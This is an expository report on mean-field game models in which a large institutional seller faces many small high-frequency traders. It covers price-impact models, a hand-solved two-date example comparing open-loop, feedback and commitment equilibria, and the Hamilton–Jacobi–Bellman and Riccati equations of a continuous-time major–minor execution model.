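# Mean-field games with one large trader and many small high-frequency traders

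## Price impact and games against a crowd

A mean-field game is a mathematical model of very many participants, each too small to affect the others alone, who all respond to the average behavior of the rest. Researchers have applied such games to bank runs, commuter traffic and epidemics. In one financial application, an institution such as a pension fund must sell more shares than the market can take at once. Many high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, try to anticipate its sales. The institution (the *large trader*) moves the price by itself. One fast firm (a *small trader*) barely moves it, but a thousand trading in the same direction do. Solving the game means finding a strategy for each trader such that neither the institution nor any fast firm would gain by changing its own. Researchers can then calculate how much the fast firms cost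 the institution or, in some cases, save it.

### How trades move the price

At any moment, buyers want only a limited number of shares near the current price. A seller who places a large order all at once uses up the best bids, then the next best, and sells the last shares at lower prices. Institutions therefore split the order into small pieces and spread them over hours or days, but the price may fall during that time for unrelated reasons. Almgren and Chriss (1999), in *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions*, formulated this trade-off as a problem with an explicit solution and separated two effects of a trade on the price.

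*Permanent impact* is the lasting one. Other participants notice the selling and lower their bids, and the price stays down at least until the order is complete. *Temporary impact* is the extra cost of trading fast: a hurried seller exhausts the nearby bids, new bids arrive, and the next price carries no trace of it. Let X be the number of shares to sell, x(t) the number still unsold at time t, and v(t) the trading rate, which is negative for a seller. In the linear version of the model the market price is

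S(t) = S0 − λ0·(X − x(t)) + random news,

and the seller actually receives S(t) + a0·v(t) per share. Each share sold thus lowers the price by λ0 however slowly the seller goes, while a0 matters only for speed.

Many later models use a third kind, *transient impact*, which fades gradually. *Optimal order execution* (Gatheral, 2011) describes a version by Anna Obizhaeva and Jiang Wang in which each trade's effect decays exponentially at a rate ρ, so about 37% of it remains after a time 1/ρ. If ρ = 0, the impact is permanent.

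Linear price impact is a convenient assumption. The lecture slides *Market impact models and optimal execution algorithms* describe a "square-root law" in measured data: the average price change over a large order grows roughly with the square root of its size, and the early trades of the order move the price more than the later ones. Almgren and Chriss themselves thought the linear formula most doubtful for temporary impact. Nearly every model that can be solved by formula still depends on linearity, because linear impact makes costs quadratic and quadratic problems have linear solutions.

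### One seller and no rivals

Suppose the seller must finish by time T. The expected shortfall, meaning the initial value X·S0 minus the expected proceeds, comes to

λ0·X²/2 + a0·∫v(t)² dt.

The first term is the same for every schedule, because the first share sells at the undisturbed price and the last at a price lower by λ0·X, for an average reduction of λ0·X/2. Only the second term depends on timing, and because it squares the selling rate, an uneven rate increases it. A seller who cares only about minimizing this cost therefore sells at the constant rate X/T. The temporary cost is then a0·X²/T, so halving the time doubles it.

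Almgren and Chriss then add a charge for risk. Unsold shares expose the seller to price swings, and the charge is φ·∫x(t)² dt, where φ is the seller's risk aversion multiplied by the variance of the price per unit of time. The best schedule now satisfies x″ = κ²x with κ² = φ/a0, and its solution is

x(t) = X · sinh(κ(T − t)) / sinh(κT).

Selling is fastest at the start and then slows down. With κT = 2, the seller begins at about twice the even rate and has 32% of the shares left halfway through, against 50% on the even schedule. A small shift from the even schedule towards early selling is worthwhile because it reduces the variance in proportion to the shift, while the expected cost rises only with the square of the shift.

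Under transient impact, the best schedule is quite different. For a seller without risk aversion, Gatheral derives a block sale at the start, a steady trickle of sales, and another block at the end. Each block contains X/(2 + ρT) shares. The first block pushes the price down, the trickle exactly offsets the recovery that would otherwise follow, and the last block can be large because there are no later sales whose price it would lower.

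The Almgren–Chriss schedule does not depend on the permanent coefficient λ0. The seller can also fix the whole schedule before the first trade, since in this model news about the price gives no reason to revise it. Anybody who knows X, T and κ can therefore compute every sale in advance.

### A few rivals

Once other traders can foresee the sales, the seller's problem becomes a game, and the "best schedule" must be redefined, usually as part of a *Nash equilibrium*. This is a set of strategies in which no trader can gain by changing only their own strategy. If Jᵢ(uᵢ; u₋ᵢ) is what trader i expects to earn with strategy uᵢ when the others play u₋ᵢ, equilibrium requires Jᵢ(uᵢ; u₋ᵢ) ≥ Jᵢ(w; u₋ᵢ) for every trader i and every alternative strategy w.

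Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2005), in *Predatory Trading*, studied such a game between a trader in financial distress, who has to sell, and others who know it. In their numerical example, two traders hold 8 shares each, and every share sold lowers the price by 1. The distressed trader sells all its shares. The other, whom they call the predator, sells its own at the same time, and the price falls from 116 to 100. The predator then buys 10 shares, and the price recovers to 110. The predator profits by continuing to sell below 110, even though it knows the price will return to that level, because its last share sells for 101 on average and costs 100.50 to buy back. The distressed trader receives an average of 108 a share; it would have received 112 if the predator had not traded.

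With several predators, each wants to buy back before the others do, so they switch from selling to buying earlier. Brunnermeier and Pedersen prove that the price overshoot shrinks towards zero as the number of predators grows. This does not show that the overshoot would vanish for one large seller facing a crowd, because their limit keeps the proportion of predators fixed, so the number of distressed sellers also grows and no trader stays large.

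Two years later a second model gave a less comforting picture. Carlin, Lobo and Viswanathan, in *Episodic Liquidity Crises* (2007), let the price depend on the traders' total holdings and also on their total trading rate, so that everyone pays for everyone else's hurry. If r is the ratio of permanent to temporary impact, each of n traders in equilibrium trades at the rate

vᵢ(t) = A·exp(−r·t·(n − 1)/(n + 1)) + Bᵢ·exp(r·t).

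The constant A is the same for every trader and reflects the average number of shares they have to trade. The Bᵢ, which sum to zero, reflect how far each trader's target is from that average. Early on the first term dominates and all the traders race to sell. Later the second term dominates, and those with nothing to sell reverse and buy back. For n = 1 the formula gives the lone seller's constant rate. For one seller and one predator, Carlin and colleagues find that the predator gains between half and four-fifths of what the seller loses, so the two together are worse off. Where temporary impact is negligible, the predator raises the seller's cost by two-thirds, from λ0·X²/2 to 5λ0·X²/6.

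In this model, the traders' joint loss grows with their number, whereas in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, the predator's gain equals the victim's loss and competition gradually eliminates the overshooting. It was therefore far from settled whether a larger crowd hurts the seller.

Such games are also hard to extend to more players. Carlin and colleagues obtain a simple formula because their traders are indifferent to risk and differ only in their targets. In general, a game with N traders involves N optimisation problems that must be solved together, and each trader must also account for the effect of its own trades on the price that everyone faces. *Trading with the Crowd* (Neuman and Voß, 2021) solves a game of this kind for any N, with transient impact, penalties on unsold shares and a common signal about future prices. But computing one trader's policy requires forecasting the group's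 entire future effect on the price. With infinitely many traders, the same task reduces to three linear equations that a computer steps forward in time.

### A crowd without a large trader

Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions, working in Paris, developed a systematic method for making this simplification in 2006 and 2007. Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines independently arrived at similar models at about the same time. The name "mean-field games" comes from physics, where a mean field replaces the separate pulls of many particles with their average.

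Cardaliaguet and Lehalle (2017), in *Mean Field Game of Controls and An Application To Trade Crowding*, apply a mean field game to order splitting. The players represent asset managers' dealing desks, each of which receives an order in the morning and has until the evening to execute it. No desk is large, and they differ only in the size of their orders. Each desk faces a temporary impact *a*, a penalty φ on inventory during the day and a penalty Γ on whatever remains at the end. The desks' average trading has a permanent impact λ.

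The solution begins with a guess of m(t), the crowd's average trading rate over the day. The price then drifts at the rate λ·m(t), and a single desk takes this drift as given because its own trades are too small to alter it.

Next comes one desk's problem. Its holding q(t) should maximise

∫(λ·m·q − a·(q′)² − φ·q²) dt − Γ·q(T)².

The first term is the gain or loss on shares it holds while the price drifts. The best path satisfies 2a·q″ = 2φ·q − λ·m, with a·q′(T) + Γ·q(T) = 0 at the close. When m = 0, this is again the Almgren–Chriss equation.

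Last, the answers must reproduce the guess. Let E(t) be the average holding of all desks. Their average trading rate is E′(t), and it has to equal m(t); this is the *consistency condition*. Averaging the desks' equations and putting E′ in place of m gives

2a·E″ + λ·E′ − 2φ·E = 0,

with E(0) known and a·E′(T) + Γ·E(T) = 0. A game among infinitely many traders has become one equation of the kind that students solve in a first course.

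Permanent impact had no influence on the lone seller's schedule, but here it makes every desk sell faster, because each wants to sell before the others push the price down. The main part of E decays at the rate λ/(4a) + √(φ/a + λ²/(16a²)). In Cardaliaguet and Lehalle's reference case (λ = 0.4, a = 0.2, φ = 0.1), this is about 1.37 per unit of time, compared with 0.71 if λ were zero.

A single desk's trading rate is E′(t) + h(t)·(E(t) − q(t))/(2a), where h is a positive function of time that reaches 2Γ at the close. Cardaliaguet and Lehalle sum this up as advice to "follow the crowd", but not too fast. On a day when the others are selling, the equation above implies that even a desk with no order to fill, q(0) = 0, should sell short in the morning and buy back later, making a round trip at the crowd's expense. High-frequency traders facing a large seller are in much the same position.

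Dealing desks may not solve fixed-point problems in practice, so Cardaliaguet and Lehalle model how they could approach the equilibrium by learning from repetitions of the same trading day. Each desk starts with an estimate of the crowd's trading rate, optimises against it, observes the actual rate with a small error, and corrects the estimate, giving less weight to each new day. The estimates end up within a multiple of the observation error of the equilibrium rate, although no desk knows that it is playing a game. The proof requires the permanent impact to be small, so the result may not apply to markets where the crowd moves the price a great deal.

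In most mean-field games, participants interact through their positions. Traders also interact through their rates of trading, because only buying and selling put new pressure on the price. Positions still matter, since a trader with much left to sell will sell faster. But each trader must guess the crowd's average trading rate, which makes this what mathematicians call a mean-field game *of controls*. Cardaliaguet and Lehalle had to give a new proof that such a game has a solution. Trading rates enter a second time in models where the crowd's current rate also worsens everyone's execution price, as in that of Carlin and colleagues.

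### One large trader among N small ones

Cardaliaguet and Lehalle mention a paper of 2015 by Jaimungal and Nourian as the one that put a large trader in front of such a crowd. What separates the two levels of play is a choice of scale. Let v0 be the large trader's rate and v1, …, vN those of the small traders, and let the price follow

dS = λ0·v0 dt + (λ/N)·(v1 + … + vN) dt + σ dW,

where the last term is random news. Each small trader has a permanent impact of λ/N, and the large trader has λ0 whatever N may be. With N = 1,000, one small trader who sells a share lowers the price by λ/1,000; if all of them sell one, it falls by λ. As N goes to infinity the sum turns into λ·m(t), the individual small trader vanishes from the price, and the large trader does not.

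Dividing by N assumes that the crowd's combined weight stays constant as the crowd grows. Without this factor, each new trader would add pressure, and the crowd's effect on the price would have no limit. Neuman and Voß remark that the factor is inessential in a game with a fixed number of traders and becomes crucial only when that number goes to infinity.

Real markets have finitely many traders, so the mean-field strategies are not quite an equilibrium there, because a small trader could still gain a little by accounting for its own impact of λ/N. They can still form an *ε-Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no participant can gain more than ε by changing only its own strategy. If ε goes to zero as N grows, the mean-field solution approximates a large finite market well. Neuman and Voß prove that their mean-field strategies form such an approximate equilibrium in a game without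 a large trader. They also show that the expected squared gap between a trader's trading rate in the N-trader equilibrium and in the mean-field one shrinks like 1/N², so ten times as many traders make the typical gap ten times smaller. Their proof of this convergence rate requires a trading period that is short enough relative to the cost and penalty parameters.

The three steps no longer suffice for the large trader. A small trader can treat m(t) as given, but a change in the large trader's plan changes what every small trader wants to do, and therefore changes the average. The large trader has to include the crowd's reaction when solving its own problem. How much reaction it can assume depends on whether one looks for an open-loop, a feedback or a commitment equilibrium.

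## A market with two trading dates, solved by hand

School algebra is enough to solve a market with two trading dates, and the open-loop, feedback and commitment equilibria already differ in a market this small. The example is invented for this report and uses round numbers rather than measured ones.

A large trader must sell one unit of stock, say 100,000 shares. It sells x at date 1 and the remaining 1 − x at date 2. The N small traders start with no shares. On average, each sells m short at date 1 and buys it back at date 2. The small traders' unit is N times smaller than the large trader's, so if m = 0.4, they sell 40,000 shares in total at date 1. *A state-constrained differential game arising in optimal portfolio liquidation* (2013) calls this kind of round trip "predatory trading".

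Orders fill at the price standing before the date's trades. Everybody therefore trades at P0 on date 1, and at date 2 everybody trades at

P0 − λ0·x − λ·m.

Under this timing rule, the small traders' purchases at date 2 come too late to support the price at which the large trader sells. The example can show how anticipatory trading hurts a large seller, but not how the same traders may help the seller when they buy back.

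Trading also has a temporary cost. The large trader pays a0·x² at date 1 and a0·(1 − x)² at date 2. A small trader who sells m pays a·m² at each date, plus a penalty φ·m² for holding a short position between the dates. These add up to c·m², where c = 2a + φ.

### The small traders' response

Take one small trader who sells w at date 1. It receives P0 for each share and buys back at a price lower by λ0·x + λ·m, so its profit is

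w·(λ0·x + λ·m) − c·w².

Its own w is too small to change the average m. The profit is highest at w = (λ0·x + λ·m)/(2c). All the small traders face the same problem and choose the same w, and the consistency condition requires that w equal m. Solving for m gives

m = λ0·x/(2c − λ).

Cheng, Wang and Xu (2024), in *Mean Field Game of High-Frequency Anticipatory Trading*, call such an outcome a "partial Nash equilibrium" because the small traders are in equilibrium with each other, while the large trader's schedule is taken as given.

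From here on, let λ0 = a0 = c = 1 and λ = 0.5. Then m = (2/3)·x. If the large trader sells 0.6 at date 1, a small trader who expects the other small traders not to sell will sell 0.3. But if they all sell 0.3, the price falls further, and each would rather have sold 0.375. Repeating the correction gives 0.394, then 0.398, and converges to 0.4. Each round removes three-quarters of the remaining error, because a small trader sells only λ/(2c) = 0.25 units more for each extra unit they expect the others to sell.

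This is why the formula needs λ < 2c. At λ = 2c, each unit of expected selling causes another full unit of selling, the large trader's sales add to that, and no m satisfies the consistency condition. Above 2c, a solution exists again. With λ = 3 and x = 0.6, for example, the formula gives m = −0.6, so the small traders all buy at date 1 while the large trader sells, because each expects the others' buying to raise the price. Their buying does raise it, and they all profit. This is technically an equilibrium, but a very fragile one, because any error in what the traders expect of each other grows by half in every round of correction. Laurière (2025) notes in *An Overview of Some Extensions of Mean Field Games* that such repeated correction typically converges when each round shrinks the error by a fixed proportion, but that this is not guaranteed in many models.

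### The large trader's reply

The large trader's cost, measured against selling everything at P0, is

C = (1 − x)·(λ0·x + λ·m) + a0·x² + a0·(1 − x)².

The first term is the fall in price on the shares left for date 2. Suppose the large trader takes m as given. Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero yields

x = 1/2 + λ·m/(4a0 − 2λ0).

Without small traders, the large trader does best to sell half its shares at each date, and the cost is 0.75. With them, it sells more at date 1, because it avoids the price fall of λ·m that the small traders cause on every share it sells then. Cheng and colleagues find similar behavior in a nine-date market that they solve numerically. The large trader trades in equal pieces when alone, and more heavily at the beginning when the small traders trade in the same direction throughout. But if the small traders dislike ending the day with a position and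 so trade against the large trader in the second half, it postpones part of its order until then.

The formula for x needs λ0 < 2a0. Otherwise the cost curve is concave, and the formula gives the most expensive split instead of the cheapest. The large trader would do better to sell more than it owns at date 1 and buy the excess back at the price its own sales had lowered. Selling 1 + y and buying back y brings in roughly (λ0 − 2a0)·y² when y is large, so it would want to sell without limit. *Optimal Execution in a Multiplayer Model of Transient Price Impact* (2016) distinguishes "price manipulation", which profits from a trader's own impact, from "order anticipation", which profits from somebody else's. The small traders here anticipate orders, and the condition λ0 < 2a0 rules out price manipulation by the large trader.

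The exact threshold depends partly on the timing rule. If a large order filled at the average of the prices before and after it, permanent impact would cost λ0/2 however the order was split, as in the Almgren–Chriss model, and the large trader's problem would have a solution for any λ0. Similar conditions also appear in richer models. In continuous time, *Periodic Trading Activities in Financial Markets* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) assumes that permanent impact does not dominate temporary impact and the inventory penalties.

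### Where the two replies meet

With the chosen numbers the large trader's reply is x = 1/2 + m/4, and the small traders' response is m = (2/3)·x. Both hold only at x = 0.6 and m = 0.4. The price at date 2 is then P0 − 0.8, of which 0.6 comes from the large trader's own sales and 0.2 from the small traders'. The large trader's cost is

0.4 × 0.8 + 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.84.

The small traders raise the large trader's cost from 0.75 to 0.84, or by 12%. The large trader limits the increase slightly by selling more early, since an even split against m = 0.4 would have cost it 0.85. Each small trader earns 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.16 = 0.16 in its own smaller unit.

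### If the large trader can bind itself

Now suppose that the large trader announces x in advance and cannot change it. The small traders respond with m = (2/3)·x, so the large trader should substitute this response into its cost before choosing x. *On finite population games of optimal trading* (2020) uses the same two steps for a large trader facing N followers. It first solves for the followers' equilibrium under a given plan, then optimises the plan with that equilibrium substituted in.

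In the example, each unit sold at date 1 now lowers the date-2 price by 1 directly and by another 0.5 × 2/3 = 1/3 through the small traders. The large trader therefore faces the same problem as a lone seller whose permanent impact is 4/3 instead of 1. A lone seller splits its sales evenly between the two dates as long as its permanent impact is below 2a0, so the best announcement is x = 0.5. The small traders sell m = 1/3, and the cost is (4/3)/4 + 1/2 = 0.833.

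The large trader sells less at date 1 than in the simultaneous game because it takes into account that its early sales lead the small traders to sell more. At x = 0.6, with m held at 0.4, selling slightly more early barely changes its cost, since 0.6 is already the best reply. But if the small traders sell another two-thirds of a unit for each extra unit it sells, the price at date 2 falls by a further 1/3 per extra unit. The large trader still has 0.4 to sell at that price, so it loses about 0.13 more for each extra unit sold early.

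Commitment lowers the large trader's cost by less than 1%, but it cuts each small trader's profit from 0.16 to 0.11.

The binding part is essential. Once the small traders have sold their 1/3, the large trader would prefer x = 0.583, which brings its cost down to 0.826. Small traders who suspected this would sell 0.389 instead of 0.333, the large trader would answer with 0.597, and the two sides would end up back at 0.6 and 0.4. (Whether a real institution can tie its hands in this way is a separate matter.)

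### Three things an equilibrium can hold fixed

In a Nash equilibrium, each player takes the others' strategies as fixed. In games that unfold over time, a strategy can be either a path of trades or a rule for trading. *Strategic Index Reconstitution* (2026) calls the equilibrium open-loop when strategies are paths and closed-loop when they are rules.

In an *open-loop equilibrium*, no participant can gain by changing its own trading path while the others' paths stay fixed. The pair x = 0.6, m = 0.4 is such an equilibrium. If the large trader moved to x = 0.5, it would assume that the small traders still sold 0.4 and expect to pay 0.85.

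In a *feedback equilibrium*, also called closed-loop, the others keep their decision rules when one trader deviates, so their trades can change in response. If everybody sends orders at the same moment on date 1, no rule can depend on x, and the open-loop answer stands. But if the small traders are fast enough to see the large order before they send their own, and they still get the price P0, their rule is m = (2/3)·x. A large trader who tests deviations against this rule faces the same calculation as one who makes a binding announcement, and gets the same x = 0.5, m = 1/3 and cost of 0.833.

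The small traders' rule has to be a best response after *every* x, including those the large trader never chooses. The rule "sell 0.4 whatever happens" fails this requirement. Against it the large trader's best choice is x = 0.6, and the small traders do then want to sell 0.4, which gives the open-loop outcome. But if the large trader had sold only 0.5, the small traders would have preferred to sell 1/3.

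In a *commitment equilibrium*, or Stackelberg equilibrium, the large trader commits to its whole plan first, and the small traders then respond to it. Chen and colleagues point out that the mathematics differs from that of the open-loop game only in the large trader's problem, where the small traders' response to the plan replaces their fixed average rate.

None of these distinctions matters when a single small trader deviates, because its trades do not move the average and the other traders have nothing to react to. Laurière observes that this is why open-loop and closed-loop versions of a standard mean-field game usually have the same equilibria, and that what each player knows becomes important once a more influential player joins.

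In *Closed-Loop Nash Competition for Liquidity*, Micheli, Muhle-Karbe and Neuman (2021) compared open-loop and closed-loop equilibria for N identical traders who follow the same signal about future returns and raise each other's execution costs. As in the two-date example, traders hold back when they expect others to react. When price impact is small and N = 10, traders in the open-loop equilibrium adjust their positions about 35% faster than a planner who chooses everybody's trades for the common good. In the closed-loop equilibrium they are somewhat slower, but still much closer to the open-loop speed than to the planner's. Micheli and colleagues conclude that open-loop models are a good and far simpler substitute, at least when the traders are all alike. That conclusion may not apply to a market with one large trader, because the traders there are not alike.

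### Why a third date changes the answer

In the two-date market, feedback and commitment give the same result because the large trader makes only one decision. After selling x at date 1, it must sell the rest at date 2, so it cannot depart from its plan. With a third date, it would also have to choose how much to sell at date 2, and could then depart from the plan it made at date 1.

Keep all the numbers, and let the large trader sell x1, x2 and x3, which add up to 1. The small traders sell m at date 1, after seeing x1 in the feedback case, and buy back at date 3. They now profit from everything that lowers the price before date 3, so their response is m = (2/3)·(x1 + x2). The three kinds of equilibrium come apart:

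| | x1 | x2 | x3 | m | Large trader's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No small traders | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.667 |
| Open-loop | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.813 |
| Feedback | 0.429 | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0.476 | 0.810 |
| Commitment | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.800 |

In the committed plan, the large trader promises to sell little at date 2. This keeps the price up until the small traders buy back, so they have less reason to sell short at date 1. But by date 2 they have already sold, and the promise can no longer affect how much they sell short. The large trader has 0.6 left, which it can now sell most cheaply in two lots of 0.3. Breaking the promise in this way would reduce its total cost from 0.80 to 0.79.

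Small traders who know that nothing binds the large trader will foresee this. Whatever x1 is, they expect the large trader to split the remainder evenly, so they sell (1 + x1)/3 at date 1. The best x1 against that rule is 3/7, which gives the feedback row of the table. The large trader still gains something because the small traders react to x1, but it can no longer influence them through x2 because it cannot make them believe that x2 will be small.

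Economists call a plan *time-inconsistent* if its author would want to change it later. *Deterministic Dynamic Stackelberg Games* (2022) cites a survey that regards this as a major drawback of open-loop Stackelberg equilibria, in which the leader commits to a path of actions. Lü, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Stackelberg Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games*, prove that the leader's best plan is time-inconsistent in a simple class of continuous-time games with one leader and one follower. Their equations for this plan contain an auxiliary variable that in effect records how much the leader has adjusted its plan to influence the follower's earlier actions. The variable is zero at the start because the follower has not yet acted. If the leader could restart the game at any moment and still choose the same plan, the variable would have to be zero at every moment. The equations would then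 force the leader's actions, and therefore the state of the whole system, to be zero, which contradicts a nonzero starting state.

The usual remedy is to work backwards, as in the feedback row. One first solves the last date as a small game in which the leader moves and the follower responds, then solves each earlier date taking the later solutions as given. Lü and colleagues trace this "feedback Stackelberg" solution to work by Simaan and Cruz in 1973.

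### Ten small traders instead of infinitely many

Everything so far assumed that a single small trader has no effect on the price. With N = 10 it has some: one small trader who sells a unit lowers the price by λ/N = 0.05. Return to the two-date market and let the large trader sell 0.6 and nine of the small traders sell 0.4 each, as the mean-field solution prescribes. The tenth sells w. The price then falls by 0.78 + 0.05·w, and the tenth trader's profit is

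w·(0.78 + 0.05·w) − w² = 0.78·w − 0.95·w².

At w = 0.4 this is 0.16. The best choice is w = 0.4105, slightly more than the mean-field amount, because the trader's own sales lower the price at which it buys back. It then earns 0.1601, so it gains about 0.0001 by leaving the mean-field strategy, less than 0.1% of its profit. The large trader gains nothing by deviating, because the ten small traders' average is exactly the m it expected. The mean-field strategies are therefore an ε-Nash equilibrium of the ten-trader market, with ε of about 0.0001.

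For any N the gain is (λ·m/N)²/(4·(c − λ/N)), so it is about a hundred times smaller with a hundred small traders than with ten. The distance to the true equilibrium shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/N. If all ten small traders allow for their own impact, the exact solution is x = 0.604 and m = 0.417, with a cost of 0.843 for the large trader. The error in m is about 4%.

The published guarantees for games with a large trader are weaker than this. Cheng and colleagues prove that the possible gain falls below any chosen ε once there are enough small traders, but they don't say how many are needed. Chen and colleagues give a rate, but only 1/√N. Their small traders start with random inventories, and the average of N random numbers typically differs from its expected value by an amount of order 1/√N. The two-date market doesn't have this source of error because all its small traders are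 identical.

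## An institution selling against many high-frequency traders

When trading is continuous, the reasoning used for the two-date market leads to differential equations. *Mean-Field Game Strategies for Optimal Execution* (Huang, Jaimungal and Nourian, 2019) solves a model of a market with an institution that is liquidating a large position, high-frequency traders who detect this, and *noise traders*, who buy and sell for reasons of their own. Jaimungal presented a first version in 2014, in *A Mean-Field Game Approach To Optimal Execution*. Jaimungal (2015), *Mean-Field Game Strategies for a Major-Minor Agent Optimal Execution Problem*, called it the first mean-field game of order execution with continuous trading. In these early versions the fast traders "trade along with the liquidator", and in the published one they "trade against" it. Both descriptions fit, because the fast traders first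 sell ahead of the institution and later buy back while it is still selling.

Nakamura (2023) restates the model equation by equation in the Japanese-language article *Mean-Field Gameを用いた最適執行戦略における期待効用と資産価値の評価*. The account below follows this version, with the symbols changed to match the earlier sections.

### The market and what each side wants

Let Q0 be the number of shares the institution still holds and q the holding of one small trader, which is negative when the trader is short. Their trading rates v0 and v change these holdings:

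dQ0 = v0 dt and dq = v dt.

The price follows the same equation as before, with a term added for the noise traders:

dS = (λ0·v0 + λ·m + θ·n) dt + σ dW.

As before, m is the small traders' average rate. The noise traders buy at a net rate n, and θ is the permanent impact of their trading. Their orders come in bursts, so n jumps up or down by an amount η at random moments and fades at the rate β in between. Huang and colleagues assume that buying and selling bursts are equally large and frequent, while Nakamura allows them to differ.

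The large trader's orders fill at S + a0·v0 and a small trader's at S + a·v, so their cash Y0 and Y changes by

dY0 = −(S + a0·v0)·v0 dt and dY = −(S + a·v)·v dt.

A seller's rate is negative, so its cash grows. Nakamura assumes that a is no larger than a0, arguing that high-frequency traders read the order book in more detail.

The large trader maximises the expected value of

Y0(T) + Q0(T)·(S(T) − Γ0·Q0(T)) − φ0·∫Q0² dt,

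and each small trader maximises the expected value of

Y(T) + q(T)·(S(T) − Γ·q(T)).

The large trader and the small traders all count their final cash and value any leftover shares at the closing price minus a penalty. The large trader may therefore end the day with some shares unsold. Requiring it to sell everything by the close would take a different solution method. Only the large trader is also penalized for holding shares during the day. The small traders have no order to fill and can hold a short position during the day without penalty, provided they close it by the end.

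All of them also know Q0. This assumption, which later models drop, is strong because institutions try to hide how much they have left to sell.

### One small trader's best response

Let E be the small traders' average holding, as before. One small trader cannot influence Q0, E or n, but all three help it to predict the price. Let V be the most it can expect to end up with, given the time, its cash y, its holding q, the price and these three quantities. If it trades in the best way, V stays constant on average as the day goes on, and any other way of trading makes V fall. Over a very short interval this becomes the *Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation*:

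∂V/∂t + (λ0·v0 + λ·m + θ·n)·∂V/∂S + (σ²/2)·∂²V/∂S² + A(V) + max over v of [v·∂V/∂q − (S + a·v)·v·∂V/∂y] = 0.

A(V) is the expected change in V from movements in Q0, E and n. At the close, V = y + q·(S − Γ·q).

That final value suggests the guess V = y + q·S + ℓ, which is cash, plus shares at the market price, plus a correction ℓ for the profits and costs still to come. The guess is linear in S, so the term with σ² disappears: price risk does not matter to the small traders. The square bracket shrinks to v·∂ℓ/∂q − a·v², which is largest at

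v = (∂ℓ/∂q)/(2a).

The final penalty is quadratic in q, so the next guess is ℓ = ℓ0 + ℓ1·q + ℓ2·q², where ℓ2 depends only on time. After substitution the equation must hold for every q, and the terms with q², with q and with neither must each add up to zero separately. The q² terms give

ℓ2′ + ℓ2²/a = 0, with ℓ2(T) = −Γ.

An equation like this, in which the unknown function appears squared, is called a *Riccati equation*. This one has the solution ℓ2 = −aΓ/(a + Γ·(T − t)). The small trader's best rate is therefore

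v = ℓ1/(2a) − Γ·q/(a + Γ·(T − t)),

which is linear in its holding.

If the trader expects no price movement, ℓ1 is zero and only the second term remains, so the trader closes its position at a constant speed until a fraction a/(a + ΓT) is left. The terms with q determine ℓ1, a weighted sum of the price drift the trader expects between now and the close. Immediate drift has a weight of 1, and the weight declines linearly to a/(a + Γ·(T − t)) for drift just before the close.

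The same rule follows from a comparison of buying a share now with valuing it at the close. An extra share bought now costs S(t) + 2a·v(t), including the higher temporary cost of the other shares bought at that moment. At the close it adds S(T) − 2Γ·q(T). At the best rate the two are equal on average, so

2a·v(t) = (expected price change until the close) − 2Γ·(expected leftover holding).

A small trader who expects to finish flat thus trades in proportion to the price change it expects over the rest of the day.

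### From one small trader to the average

All small traders have the same ℓ1 and ℓ2 and differ only in q. The average of their rates is therefore the rate of a trader with the average holding:

m = (ℓ1 + 2ℓ2·E)/(2a).

Models without this linearity require tracking the whole distribution of holdings, not just the average, with a second equation called the Fokker-Planck equation. *Regulation or Competition* (2025) explicitly solves such a pair of equations for large and small traders who can use both ordinary exchanges and dark pools, venues that keep orders hidden.

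The drift in ℓ1 depends on what the large trader, the other small traders and the noise traders are about to do. In the model, Q0, E and n together determine all of this up to random shocks, and ℓ1 turns out to be linear in them: ℓ1 = p0 + p1·Q0 + p2·E + p3·n, where each p is a function of time. The average rate then has the form

m = g0 + g1·Q0 + g2·E + g3·n.

These four functions of time, g0 to g3, are the crowd's decision rule. The consistency condition requires that the rule everybody expects is the one that the best responses produce:

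g0 = p0/(2a), g1 = p1/(2a), g2 = (p2 + 2ℓ2)/(2a), g3 = p3/(2a).

### What the large trader takes as given

The large trader optimises against the rule, assuming that the functions g0 to g3 would stay the same if it adopted another strategy. It does allow for its own effect on the path of m. It knows that selling faster will lower Q0, that the small traders will then trade differently because of g1, and that their average holding will change, with further effects through g2. The result is a feedback equilibrium in the sense of the two-date example, and Huang and colleagues accordingly call their solutions feedback strategies.

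The large trader's Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation differs from a small trader's in two respects. Its own trades move the price of the shares it still holds, and it pays the charge φ0. With the value function Y0 + Q0·S + h0 + h1·Q0 + h2·Q0², its best rate is

v0 = [h1 + (λ0 + 2h2)·Q0]/(2a0),

and h2 satisfies the Riccati equation

h2′ + (λ0 + 2h2)²/(4a0) − φ0 + g1·(λ + ∂h1/∂E) = 0, with h2(T) = −Γ0.

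The last term of this equation contains the small traders' reaction. A large trader who took their path as fixed would leave this term out, and h2 would be the same as for a lone seller. Because g1 is negative (the small traders sell more when the institution has more left to sell), the term has the same effect as a higher φ0 whenever λ + ∂h1/∂E is positive. Unsold shares attract short selling, which gives the large trader another reason to sell them.

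### The fixed point

The small traders' rule depends on the large trader's rate, and the large trader's rate depends on their rule. The equation for p1, for example, contains both h2 and g1:

p1′ + (p1 + λ0)·(λ0 + 2h2)/(2a0) + (p2 + λ)·g1 + p1·ℓ2/a = 0.

To find an equilibrium, one would start from some g0 to g3, solve the large trader's equations for the h's, insert the g's and h's into the small traders' equations, and calculate new g's from the p's. An equilibrium is a set of functions that this procedure leaves unchanged. The problem is deterministic because the unknowns depend only on time. The random quantities Q0, E and n enter only when a trader applies the finished rule.

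Since g0 to g3 follow directly from the p's, one can also eliminate them and solve for all the remaining unknowns at once. These have known values at the close, and Nakamura calculates them backwards from there in small steps with a standard numerical method. The solution may not extend back to the start of the day, since solutions of Riccati equations can become infinite in finite time.

For most of the day, the small traders' rule is simple enough to guess. Suppose everybody expects to hold almost nothing at the close. The large trader will then sell its remaining Q0 shares, the small traders will on average sell E (or buy back, if E is negative), and the present burst of noise orders will bring another n/β shares of buying before it fades. The price should therefore change by θ·n/β − λ0·Q0 − λ·E, and the average small trader trades at the rate

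m = (θ·n/β − λ0·Q0 − λ·E)/(2a).

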